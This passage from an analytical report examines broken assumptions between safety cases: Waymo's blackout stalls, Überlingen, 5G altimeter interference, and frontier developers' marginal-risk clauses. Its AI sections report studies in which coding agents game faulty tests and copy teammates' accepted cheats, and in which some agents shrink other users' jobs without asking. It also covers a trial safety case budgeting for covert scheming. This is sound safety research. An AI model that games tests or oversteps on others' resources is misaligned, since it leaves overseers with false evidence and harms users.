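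In this case the company had broken one of its own assumptions, that requests would arrive no faster than it could answer them. It had set up the confirmation checks during early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages. A made-up example shows why that experience could be misleading. Suppose ten staff each answer one request a minute, and during an outage each car drives for 20 minutes before it needs an answer.

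| Cars | Requests answered per minute | Minutes each car waits | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 5 | About 1 | About 5 |
| 800 | 10 (the most staff can manage) | 60 | 600 |

With 800 cars and ten answers a minute, each car gets an answer only once every 80 minutes. It drives for 20 minutes and stands still for the other 60, so three-quarters of the fleet is stationary at any moment. The backlog starts to build at around 210 cars, when all ten staff are constantly busy. A company that had watched 100 cars operate during an outage would have seen no queue, but it could have seen that its staff were busy about half the time.

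Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they send fewer confirmation requests. In the example, halving the requests would still leave 400 of the 800 cars stopped. The remedy could clear the queue, but only if each car drove for almost 80 minutes between requests.

Waymo's account is plausible, but it is the company's own and leaves out figures an outsider would need, such as the number of requests, the number of staff and how long cars waited. The 7,000 successful crossings don't establish much on their own. If one extra car had stalled for every 100 that got across, 70 cars would have blocked junctions across the city.

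The city's emergency managers asked residents to stay at home, and according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*, police and fire crews had to direct traffic by hand at important junctions. Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over so that they wouldn't add to the congestion or block emergency vehicles. So many dark traffic lights would have caused jams even without robotaxis, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the stalled cars added.

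A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out another difficulty. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard if the company's software and procedures treat each car as independent. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they could spend the first hour on cars that other cars are still blocking.

No public record shows that anybody had identified the danger of a backlog in advance, and people outside the company would have struggled to. Markey (2026), a US senator who had investigated how robotaxi companies use remote staff, asked NHTSA in March 2026 to investigate too, and described the industry as deeply opaque about its reliance on them. Silicon Canals reports that robotaxis became stranded in San Francisco gridlock again in 2026, and that several ran out of battery and had to be towed. That jam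 had other causes, so it doesn't show that the December fix for dark traffic lights failed, but it does show that robotaxis can still get stranded for reasons the fix doesn't address.

### Überlingen: a climb order and a descent order

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Lake Constance. Both carried TCAS, a system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS computers coordinate and issue opposite instructions, "climb" to one crew and "descend" to the other.

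BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Time before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 seconds | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 seconds | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
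| 13 seconds | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, and the controller doesn't hear |
| 0 seconds | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", but the instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Tupolev and the Boeing both kept descending and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had also switched off part of the ground warning system and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't get through. This helps explain why the aircraft came so close. TCAS was meant to prevent a collision when everything else had failed, and its designers had assumed that pilots would follow its instructions. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*,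 a study of the accident by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists the assumption that crews would not manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS instruction among those that failed.

The accident happened because two rules were not coordinated. In the table below, the Tupolev obeys either TCAS or the controller. The Boeing, which had no order from the controller, either obeys TCAS or stays level.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
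|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | They separate | They separate |
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | They collide | The Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |

The last figure assumes that the Tupolev would have descended exactly as it did. Three of the four combinations would probably have avoided a collision. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had given priority to the controller or if both had given it to TCAS, so each airline's rule could work as long as the other crew followed the same one.

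The crews had been trained from different documents. The Boeing's airline based its training on FAA guidance, which was clear that pilots should obey TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and a table presented TCAS instructions as recommendations. The same manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction, so once the controller had ordered a descent, the crew couldn't follow everything in the manual. The equipment maker's own guide for pilots called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean the controller had priority.

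The rules from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, didn't settle the matter either. One document allowed pilots to use their best judgement in a conflict. ICAO did clearly warn against manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but in a volume made up mainly of technical specifications. Controllers were not to interfere once a pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this rule depended on the report reaching them in time. The Boeing's crew made their report 23 seconds after the TCAS instruction because the radio channel had been busy, and by then the controller was attending to another aircraft.

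TCAS had some protection against disobedient pilots because it could reverse its instructions during an encounter if the situation changed. To prevent frequent reversals, the designers allowed this only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended together, so they never met the conditions.

### The warning from Japan

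The same thing had almost happened 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001 a controller in Tokyo mixed up two flight numbers and told a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 to descend. TCAS then instructed the 747 to climb and a DC-10 from the same airline to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended towards each other. They avoided a collision only because the pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved at the last moment. The manoeuvre injured 100 of the 427 people on the 747, nine seriously, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission.

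The commission's predecessor proposed in June 2001 that officials survey real cases of TCAS instructions and look for improvements. The final report went further and recommended that pilots obey TCAS with very few exceptions, even when a controller tells them otherwise. It also asked ICAO to put this in its rules. The commission approved the report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

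There were signs of trouble before the near miss. The FAA's study describes a disagreement about the purpose of TCAS at a congressional hearing in 1992, when pilots wanted a system of last resort and earlier documents had described a more general backup. In 1997, ICAO tried to correct training deficiencies that regulators in several countries had observed. Many people therefore knew that crews were learning different things, but nobody had prevented airlines from flying in European airspace with a manual that gave the controller priority over TCAS.

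ICAO's strengthened rules took effect on 27 November 2003, almost three years after the near miss. A new version of TCAS, published in 2008, could reverse its instructions in more situations, which helps when a crew disobeys them despite the rules. Pilots still need reminding to follow TCAS instructions, which was the main lesson of the Japanese incident. *Near collision over Yaizu*, published in the ACAS II Bulletin in January 2022, retold the incident because that lesson remained valid.

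### Radio altimeters and 5G

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by sending a weak signal downwards and detecting the reflection. Pilots use the reading when they land in poor visibility, and so do automatic systems that warn of high ground or raise the aircraft's nose before touchdown. TCAS, the last defence against a collision, also uses it. The version on the Tupolev stopped issuing climb and descend instructions when a descending aircraft was below about 900 feet. Interference that made the altimeter read far too low could therefore stop TCAS from issuing those instructions.

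The altimeters operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. The FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) explains that before 2020 the neighbouring frequencies carried satellite services and other weak signals, which didn't interfere. Manufacturers could therefore sell altimeters that did little to block strong signals from those frequencies, and the aircraft were safe with them. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies in the United States, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to mobile networks, whose powerful signals the existing altimeters were poorly equipped to block.

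Aviation organisations saw early that 5G networks might interfere with radar altimeters. ICAO describes several research projects that began while American agencies were still planning to reassign the frequencies. *Potential 5G Interference to Radar Altimeters Frequently Asked Questions* (RTCA, 2022) records that RTCA, an American body that develops standards for aviation equipment, set up a group in April 2020 to study the FCC's decision. The group tested altimeters to find how much interference they could tolerate, then compared the results with the signals that 5G networks would emit.

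The study, published in October 2020, found a "major risk" of harmful interference on every type of civil aircraft (AIN, *RTCA Warns of 5G's Effect on Radar Altimeters*, 2020). It also concluded that the aviation industry couldn't adequately reduce the risk "acting alone" and would need the mobile companies' help (Flight Safety Foundation, 2020). Aviation associations asked for a suspension of the frequency auction due that December (General Aviation News, 2020), but it went ahead.

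Both sides of the dispute then took temporary measures. Mobile companies limited their signals near airports and delayed full power for more than a year. Verizon, AT&T and 19 other licence holders made voluntary commitments on power levels that last until 1 January 2028. In 2023 the FAA issued orders restricting some operations by aircraft whose altimeters couldn't tolerate the interference, and many operators had to fit better equipment. The FAA was still issuing such orders in 2026. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) repeats that altimeters "cannot be relied upon" if 5G signals interfere with them.

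A permanent rule followed in July 2026. By then, Congress had already required a second auction, for frequencies even closer to those the altimeters use. The new mobile band will reach 4.14 gigahertz, shrinking the gap between the mobile networks and the altimeters from 220 megahertz to 60. The FAA now requires altimeters that can withstand these signals. Large airlines must have them by 30 December 2030, one day before the new networks may start, and most other aircraft must have them by 31 October 2034.

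This time the two regulators worked together. The FCC also tightened the limit on how much power mobile transmitters may leak into the altimeters' band. On one measure, the limit fell from −13 to −46 decibel-milliwatts per megahertz, a reduction of about 2,000 times. The FAA estimates that replacing the altimeters will cost between $4.8 billion and $7.1 billion. The auction winners will pay for American operators' replacements through a rebate, and foreign operators will have to pay for their own.

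The voluntary commitments end almost three years before the first deadline for new altimeters. Unless the companies extend them or the FCC's new rules replace them, the FAA will have to rely on its restrictions on flights to keep aircraft safe in the meantime.

### Most of these assumptions had been noticed

The four cases differ in how long people knew about a problem before anybody with authority dealt with it.

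| Case | Who relied on the assumption | Early warning | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency scenes | Fire service | First report in the file, April 2022 | NHTSA's letter, July 2026 | 51 months |
| Power cut | Waymo | None on public record | Waymo's update, December 2025 | Days after the event |
| Überlingen | Designers of TCAS | Near miss in Japan, January 2001 | ICAO's stronger rules, November 2003 | 34 months |
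| Radio altimeters | Altimeter makers and the FAA | RTCA's study, October 2020 | FAA's rule, July 2026 | 69 months |

The responses aren't equivalent, because NHTSA asked for action in a letter, while ICAO and the FAA imposed requirements through rules. Temporary measures also protected aircraft from 5G long before the final rule. Even so, the delay was by far the shortest in the Waymo case, the only one in which a single organisation relied on the assumption, held the evidence and could change the system. Waymo appears not to have noticed the assumption before its cars stalled, but it was then clear who had to fix the problem.

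For the most part, no single body was responsible for the other three assumptions. San Francisco's firefighters knew about the cars but couldn't regulate them. The state commission could, but it approved the expansion despite having heard the fire chief's objections. Japanese investigators knew that pilots might obey a controller instead of TCAS, but they couldn't rewrite a Russian airline's manual. The FAA could ground aircraft, but it couldn't tell the FCC which frequencies to sell.

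An assumption can also change from one kind to the other. While satellites were using the frequencies next to those used by altimeters, those frequencies were quiet, and few people had reason to write that down. When the FCC reassigned the band, specialists identified the problem within months. It was then widely known for years, but no single body could solve it.

### Which view would have caught each one

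The first view, which assures one system within stated limits, had the best chance of exposing the broken assumption in the power cut. Remote staff are part of Waymo's service, so a thorough safety case would have covered what happens when many cars need help at once. Waymo could have worked this out from its own data, with a calculation similar to the one above. The first view also covers the cars that drove over hoses, since a developer should test whether its car can recognise a fire scene. It is much weaker on blocked routes, where the car has stopped as designed.

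A contract check would have found the contradiction behind Überlingen. TCAS depended on crews obeying it, but the Tupolev's manual required them to obey the controller. The German investigators found this by comparing the airlines' manuals, the maker's guide and the international rules. Anybody could have done this before the collision, but an airline had no reason to read another airline's manual. The Japanese commission asked for one clear ICAO rule for everyone, which is the equivalent of a shared infrastructure case.

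Engineers might also have found this danger by analysing the whole system of systems. A diagram of who directs whom would have shown that the Tupolev's crew received instructions from both TCAS and the controller, and that the controller learned of TCAS instructions only if a pilot reported them by radio. The same method suits the blocked fire engines, as the example of the invented city showed, and it might have prompted someone to ask how many Waymo cars could need help in the same hour.

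Revising the case as the world changes (the fourth view) would have caught the altimeter problem, and in effect it did. The context changed in March 2020, and by October RTCA had traced the consequences to every type of civil aircraft. San Francisco's firefighters were also doing a version of this by keeping a file of the failures they suffered. But no threshold obliged a company or a regulator to respond, so each report could end with a note that somebody would pass it on.

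All four views are mainly ways of finding assumptions, but in three of these four cases, somebody with a duty to act on the assumption would have helped more than a method that found it sooner. The second view comes closest to assigning that duty, because a contract names who must keep each promise. The mobile companies' commitments worked like this, but they were voluntary and will expire.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

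The right warning is easy to find once the outcome is known. Suppose a regulator receives 2,000 warnings during a period with 20 accidents, and 18 of the accidents had a warning on file. An investigator who starts from the accidents finds a neglected warning for 90% of them, but for an official reading the warnings as they arrive, less than 1% precede an accident. The investigator will therefore think the official was careless, even though the official may have acted reasonably.

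This defence is stronger in some cases than in others. One officer's worry about two driverless cars at a red light was a guess, and a regulator could fairly have waited for more evidence. Waiting after fifty-five reports of actual interference is much harder to excuse. The near miss in Japan was stronger evidence still, because TCAS's central assumption had failed in service with 677 people aboard the two aircraft. The investigators responded with reasonable care, but at least a few months too slowly, given how long ICAO then took to change its rules.

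Warnings can also look wrong because people acted on them. A member of the public told the FAA that its altimeter rule might be unnecessary, since no systemic interference had occurred and the existing restrictions had kept flights safe. The lack of interference could mean that RTCA exaggerated the risk, or equally that the power limits and flight restrictions worked. The safety record alone can't show which, because nobody ran full-power networks near unmodified aircraft.

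The choice of cases creates a further bias because all four assumptions broke in public. When an engineer corrects a bad assumption during a design review, no accident investigator writes a report, so cases like these can't show what share of broken assumptions people find in time. They probably also make unowned assumptions look more common than they are. A long paper trail means somebody wrote warnings, and an assumption that nobody noticed leaves no such trail. If it causes an accident that investigators attribute to something else, it may never be recorded.

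A fairer test would start with the warnings, taking every report that a fire service or an airline files in one year, before anyone knows which ones matter, and following them for a decade. The survey that Japanese investigators proposed in June 2001 was a step in this direction. A full count of TCAS instructions would include the crews who disobeyed and came to no harm, whose flights accident reports leave out.

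## Do AI agents judged safe alone stay safe together?

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing software. Researchers can record every run of an agent, including those in which nothing goes wrong. Developers usually test agents one at a time, but researchers can then put the same agents in a group and count how often their behaviour changes, which is hard to do with drivers or airline crews.

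### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. For example, an agent asked to write a sorting program might write one that recognises the list in the test and prints the expected answer. This matters for safety cases because engineers often use passed tests as evidence.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. About four-fifths of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which produced these results:

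| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Sees only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Sees a teammate's cheat that passed as accepted work | 94% |
| Sees the same, plus a note that an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Sees a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them, had judged it | 34% |

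The second row involves no teammates. When Vaid first put agents in teams, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. A later experiment traced this to the sentence about acceptance in the team's instructions. A developer could have found that part of the problem by testing one agent with those instructions. But the jump from 4% to 94% depends on what other agents have done, so testing an agent alone would miss it.

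Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours, with no label to show whether it had been accepted. Of the planted agents, one always cheated and 64 were always honest. The other 191 agents could do either. On one programming problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

A developer who used the 7% rate from isolated agents to predict this would have expected about 13 cheats among the 191 agents, but by the last round there were about 57. On the networks' other problem, the developer would have expected about 214 cheats in 3,055 submissions, but there were none. The 7% was also imprecise, since it came from 4 cheats among 60 agents, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 16%.

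Across the networks, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time. If x is the share of agents with a cheating neighbour, the overall rate is

0.44x + 0.02(1 − x).

This gives 6% if a tenth of the agents have such a neighbour, 23% if half do and 40% if nine-tenths do. Tests on isolated agents can't measure x, because it depends on which agents see whose work and on how many agents cheated in the previous round.

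Copying can't explain all of the cheating, because the planted cheater had only six neighbours, too few to account for most of the 11% at the start. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when they saw no work. Seeing honest failures may therefore have started some of the cheating that later spread.

The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites research by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. A good result in one setting may therefore not carry over to another. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

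Warnings worked well if they came before the cheated work was accepted. When one teammate had cheated and nobody had accepted the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might help too, but nobody has tested that.

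### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Anthropic models to study a less obvious failure, in which each agent does its own job but the finished product is less safe.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. On that budget the software could treat only 14 patients, so it could catch at most half the cases. Meeting the 95% target meant catching 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up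 to save money.

In the other main task, they built software to recommend 50 news articles that would attract many views but contain little misinformation. The team had a project manager and eight programmers, who couldn't message one another. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how far the team's score fell below a single agent's.

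| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12 to 17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12 to 17 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on the news task and the largest on the other. A developer who tested a Mythos team only on the news task might have concluded that teams were nearly as safe as single agents.

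Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Kelly warns of much the same problem when a safety case is divided up, with each team assuming another is dealing with a hazard. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice missed patients or try to fix the problem. In the sepsis task, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average across the models, but only 4 points higher once the researchers allowed for those three behaviours.

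That is suggestive but not proof, because the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random, and the language model that looked for them in the transcripts already knew how each run had ended. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought sepsis teams back to the single agent's level, but left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of that level on the news task.

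A similar remedy worked for teams that wrote consulting proposals. Adding a lead responsible for ethics raised Opus 4.1's scores above the single agent's. However, all the models were Anthropic's, and a single agent is only a convenient standard. No software could meet both sepsis goals, so a team that caught fewer cases also spent less.

### When each agent serves a different person

The agents in those teams at least worked for the same employer. On a road, each vehicle serves its own passengers and owner. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested something closer to this by giving each user a separate agent and making the agents share something scarce. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, using up to five models in 77 scenarios. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of their four settings:

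| What the users shared | Measure | Coordinator | Team that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for releasing code | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals, bookings and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A team member nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time when it ordered. Similarly, the controller at Überlingen didn't hear the Boeing crew's report.

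In the computing budget task, larger teams were more passive. For one OpenAI model, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% as the team grew from 4 to 16 agents. Some models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between four and seven times per run, although Opus 5 never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with this interference, so anyone who looked only at the total score would have missed the harm to individual users.

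Most of these failures, such as a late computing job, reduce usefulness rather than safety. The clinic results matter more for safety, but the researchers designed those scenarios so that agents had to compete, and nobody knows how often real clinics or offices would produce the same conflicts.

### Groups that did better

Groups can also beat a single agent. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader that ranked jobs by value, teams sharing a computing budget outperformed the single coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not sixteen. In the clinic, explicit booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%. The coordinator scored 84%, but it did not have those instructions, so the comparison is uneven.

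More communication didn't always help. Opus 5 agents at the clinic did better when they couldn't message one another (81% against 70% in matched runs), perhaps because they could still read shared patient notes. Having a leader didn't help everywhere either. When the researchers reran failed group orders with Opus 5, 45% succeeded with no changes, 47% succeeded with one agent in charge of checkout, and 73% succeeded when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages.

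One experiment shows why individual agents' behaviour isn't enough to predict a group's. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete, and each agent chose whether to send its request to an option called A. The researchers put a number in each agent's prompt. In half the trials, all the agents in a group got the same number, and in the other half they got different numbers. The full set of prompts was otherwise identical.

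With one OpenAI model, 160 of 216 agents chose A when all the agents in a group had the same number, and 158 did when their numbers differed. But groups completed an average of 5.1 jobs with the same number and 7.25 with different ones. The difference came from how the choices were split within each group. Agents with identical prompts presumably tended to make the same choice, so some groups sent too many requests to A and others too few. Similarly, 400 taxis that stop at the same time cause more trouble than 400 that stop on different days.

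Groups of agents have also done impressive work, but success at a task is weak evidence of safety. Paliskara and colleagues note that OpenAI used many agents to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about how fluids move. They also cite research by Shen and colleagues in which simulated firms staffed by AI teams were more effective than single agents but less aligned with the standards their developers wanted.

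A safety case for a group of agents needs tests of that group, with the same instructions, shared records and division of work it will have when deployed. Evidence about single agents can show which models to start with, but it can't replace those tests.

### The outside elements in the RobotCorp case

Many companies will build groups of AI agents from models they buy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. The company wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write some of its software.

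The top claim is that over three months the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm, which means a loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty. The researchers divide this allowance by cause:

| Cause of harm | Allowance | Where the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing the agent | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
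| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

Scheming here means the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with the company's. Three-quarters of the allowance therefore depends on safety cases that the researchers left out of their project. Leaving them out is reasonable for a trial, but a real company would need all of them to support the top claim.

The case also relies on, but does not assure, the Gemini model as supplied, the internet and wider network, RobotCorp's other departments, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the decision. RobotCorp assures only its own configuration of the model. If it changes the model version, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again. This works if RobotCorp knows about the change, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction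 for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that suppliers may update their models without telling the companies that use them.

RobotCorp couldn't fill the gap with Google DeepMind's own safety case about scheming, because that case assumed Google's internal oversight, which customers don't get with the model. This resembles the controllability pitfall, where a company buys a car whose safety ratings assume a driver. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp. Barrett and colleagues took Google DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. They want AI developers to do what makers of safety-critical components do in other industries, and give customers a safety case for the model itself. That safety case would state the conditions under which it holds, so it would in effect be one half of a safety contract.

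Inside the boundary, much depends on checks failing independently. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of harmful code. If their misses are unrelated, 1% gets past both, but if they share blind spots, up to 10% does. Barrett and colleagues list shared weaknesses as an open defeater and warn that the agent could create them by helping to write the tools. Vaid's results suggest another defeater. If RobotCorp ran several agents that could read one another's accepted code, one bad change that passed the checks could make the other agents more likely to produce similar ones.

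The safety case is unfinished, and most of the evidence for its new controls doesn't exist yet, so the researchers changed the decision it had to support. RobotCorp's chief executive would decide whether to pay for more work on the controls, rather than whether to approve the agent for use.

### Judging a model against its competitors

The companies that develop the most advanced models face a related problem, because the danger from one model depends partly on which others people can use. Their safety frameworks, the policies that set the safeguards a model needs before release, often address this by considering marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research group GovAI, found that the frameworks of at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft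 and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline.

In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said it might adjust security levels if a model's capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta asked whether its model would "uniquely enable" a threat, while Microsoft considered how much help a model gave beyond what was already available.

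In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards "more protective". In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

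Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If that argument is a major part of the justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. If Anthropic instead clearly leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

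### The case for these clauses

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. A simpler argument is that if anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, strict limits on a second model will do little to stop a determined attacker.

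Comparison is also sometimes the best evidence available. Lee and colleagues observe that many AI systems replace people or older software that nobody ever certified, so developers can often argue only that the new system is no worse. Williams and colleagues criticize using competitors as a baseline, but agree that marginal risk is generally a sensible measure and easier to estimate than absolute risk.

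Clear clauses may also be more honest than promises that companies would abandon under pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving one Anthropic insider's personal views, says the company's policy always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better on balance than commitments nobody will follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

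### How the baseline can move

Each developer's release becomes part of the next developer's baseline. Suppose the riskiest available model has a risk of 100 on some scale, and every developer considers an increase of up to 10% too small to matter. The first release takes the risk to 110, the second to 121 and the eighth to 214. The risk has more than doubled, although no single release raised it by more than 10%. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a sudden version, in which one company's weak safeguards lead many others to lower theirs at the same time.

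OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent the gradual increase in risk if every developer made it and could measure the others' risk accurately. But companies keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do, which could lead developers to overestimate a rival's risk. Suppose each developer overestimates its rival's risk by 20% and aims for 5% below that estimate. Its actual risk is then 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times its rival's. After six such steps the risk has again more than doubled, even though each developer believed it was more careful than its rival.

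Each developer takes the behaviour of the other developers' agents as given, so no developer's argument supports a claim about all the agents together. Two safety contracts that each assume the other holds have the same flaw.

The total harm also depends on the number of users. Suppose a chatbot with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. With a million users, that is 10 people. If a rival with nine million users weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises to 100, though neither product is worse than the other. Williams and colleagues add that people may combine two models to do harm that neither would make possible alone. The clauses are therefore easiest to defend for dangers that one freely available model already creates in full, and hardest for accidents that become more common with use.

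A fixed baseline avoids the drift. Williams and colleagues mention comparing new models with those available in 2023, and Anthropic uses that year to define one of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In the numerical example, the eighth developer would then have to report an increase of 114% over the original level, rather than 10% over the seventh release. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Both measures would make the accumulated increase visible, though neither forces anyone to stop.

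## Who should answer for the gaps between safety cases?

Nobody can make a company stop unless a rule assigns responsibility for preventing the harm. No such rule covers the road system as a whole. MISRA observed in 2024 that no one organisation is responsible for assuring that vehicles, roads, road users and supporting services work together to avoid harm. It added that neither road transport nor any comparable service has an overall safety argument. MISRA expects this to continue, because different organisations run the parts and nobody coordinates them.

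MISRA doesn't assign responsibility for the gaps between safety cases. It could plausibly fall to the newcomer whose system changes the situation, the operator of the shared infrastructure, a regulator, or everyone involved, under a duty to share information.

### The case for each candidate

The newcomer is the first to know what it plans to deploy. The taxi company chooses its launch date and fleet size, and it earns the fares, while the fire service would have to guess which of many possible inventions to prepare for. Lord Robens's principle that whoever creates a risk should control it also supports making the newcomer answer for the gaps.

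Whoever runs the shared streets, airspace or network deals with all of its users. A city transport department could compare the taxi company's map with those of the fire and ambulance services, and it would still exist if the taxi company went out of business.

A regulator can give orders to organisations that don't answer to each other. It can also apply one rule to every taxi company, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one.

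The argument for a general duty to share information is that nobody has to predict who will notice a problem. In the invented city, neither organisation alone could calculate the chance of a blocked engine. The duty also imposes little burden, since nobody has to redesign anything until a conflict turns up.

Existing arrangements mix these answers and differ in who must look for a neighbour's assumptions, who must be told, and what happens if nobody acts.

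### Defence: somebody is in charge

The UK Ministry of Defence has an advantage over a city because it commands most of the people involved. Under its ASEMS guidance, a project team should reconcile the safety cases for a system's parts with the case for the whole. If the equipment joins a larger system, the official responsible for that system should be satisfied that the equipment is safe enough. A contractor may write the safety case, but a named member of the project team keeps ultimate ownership of it.

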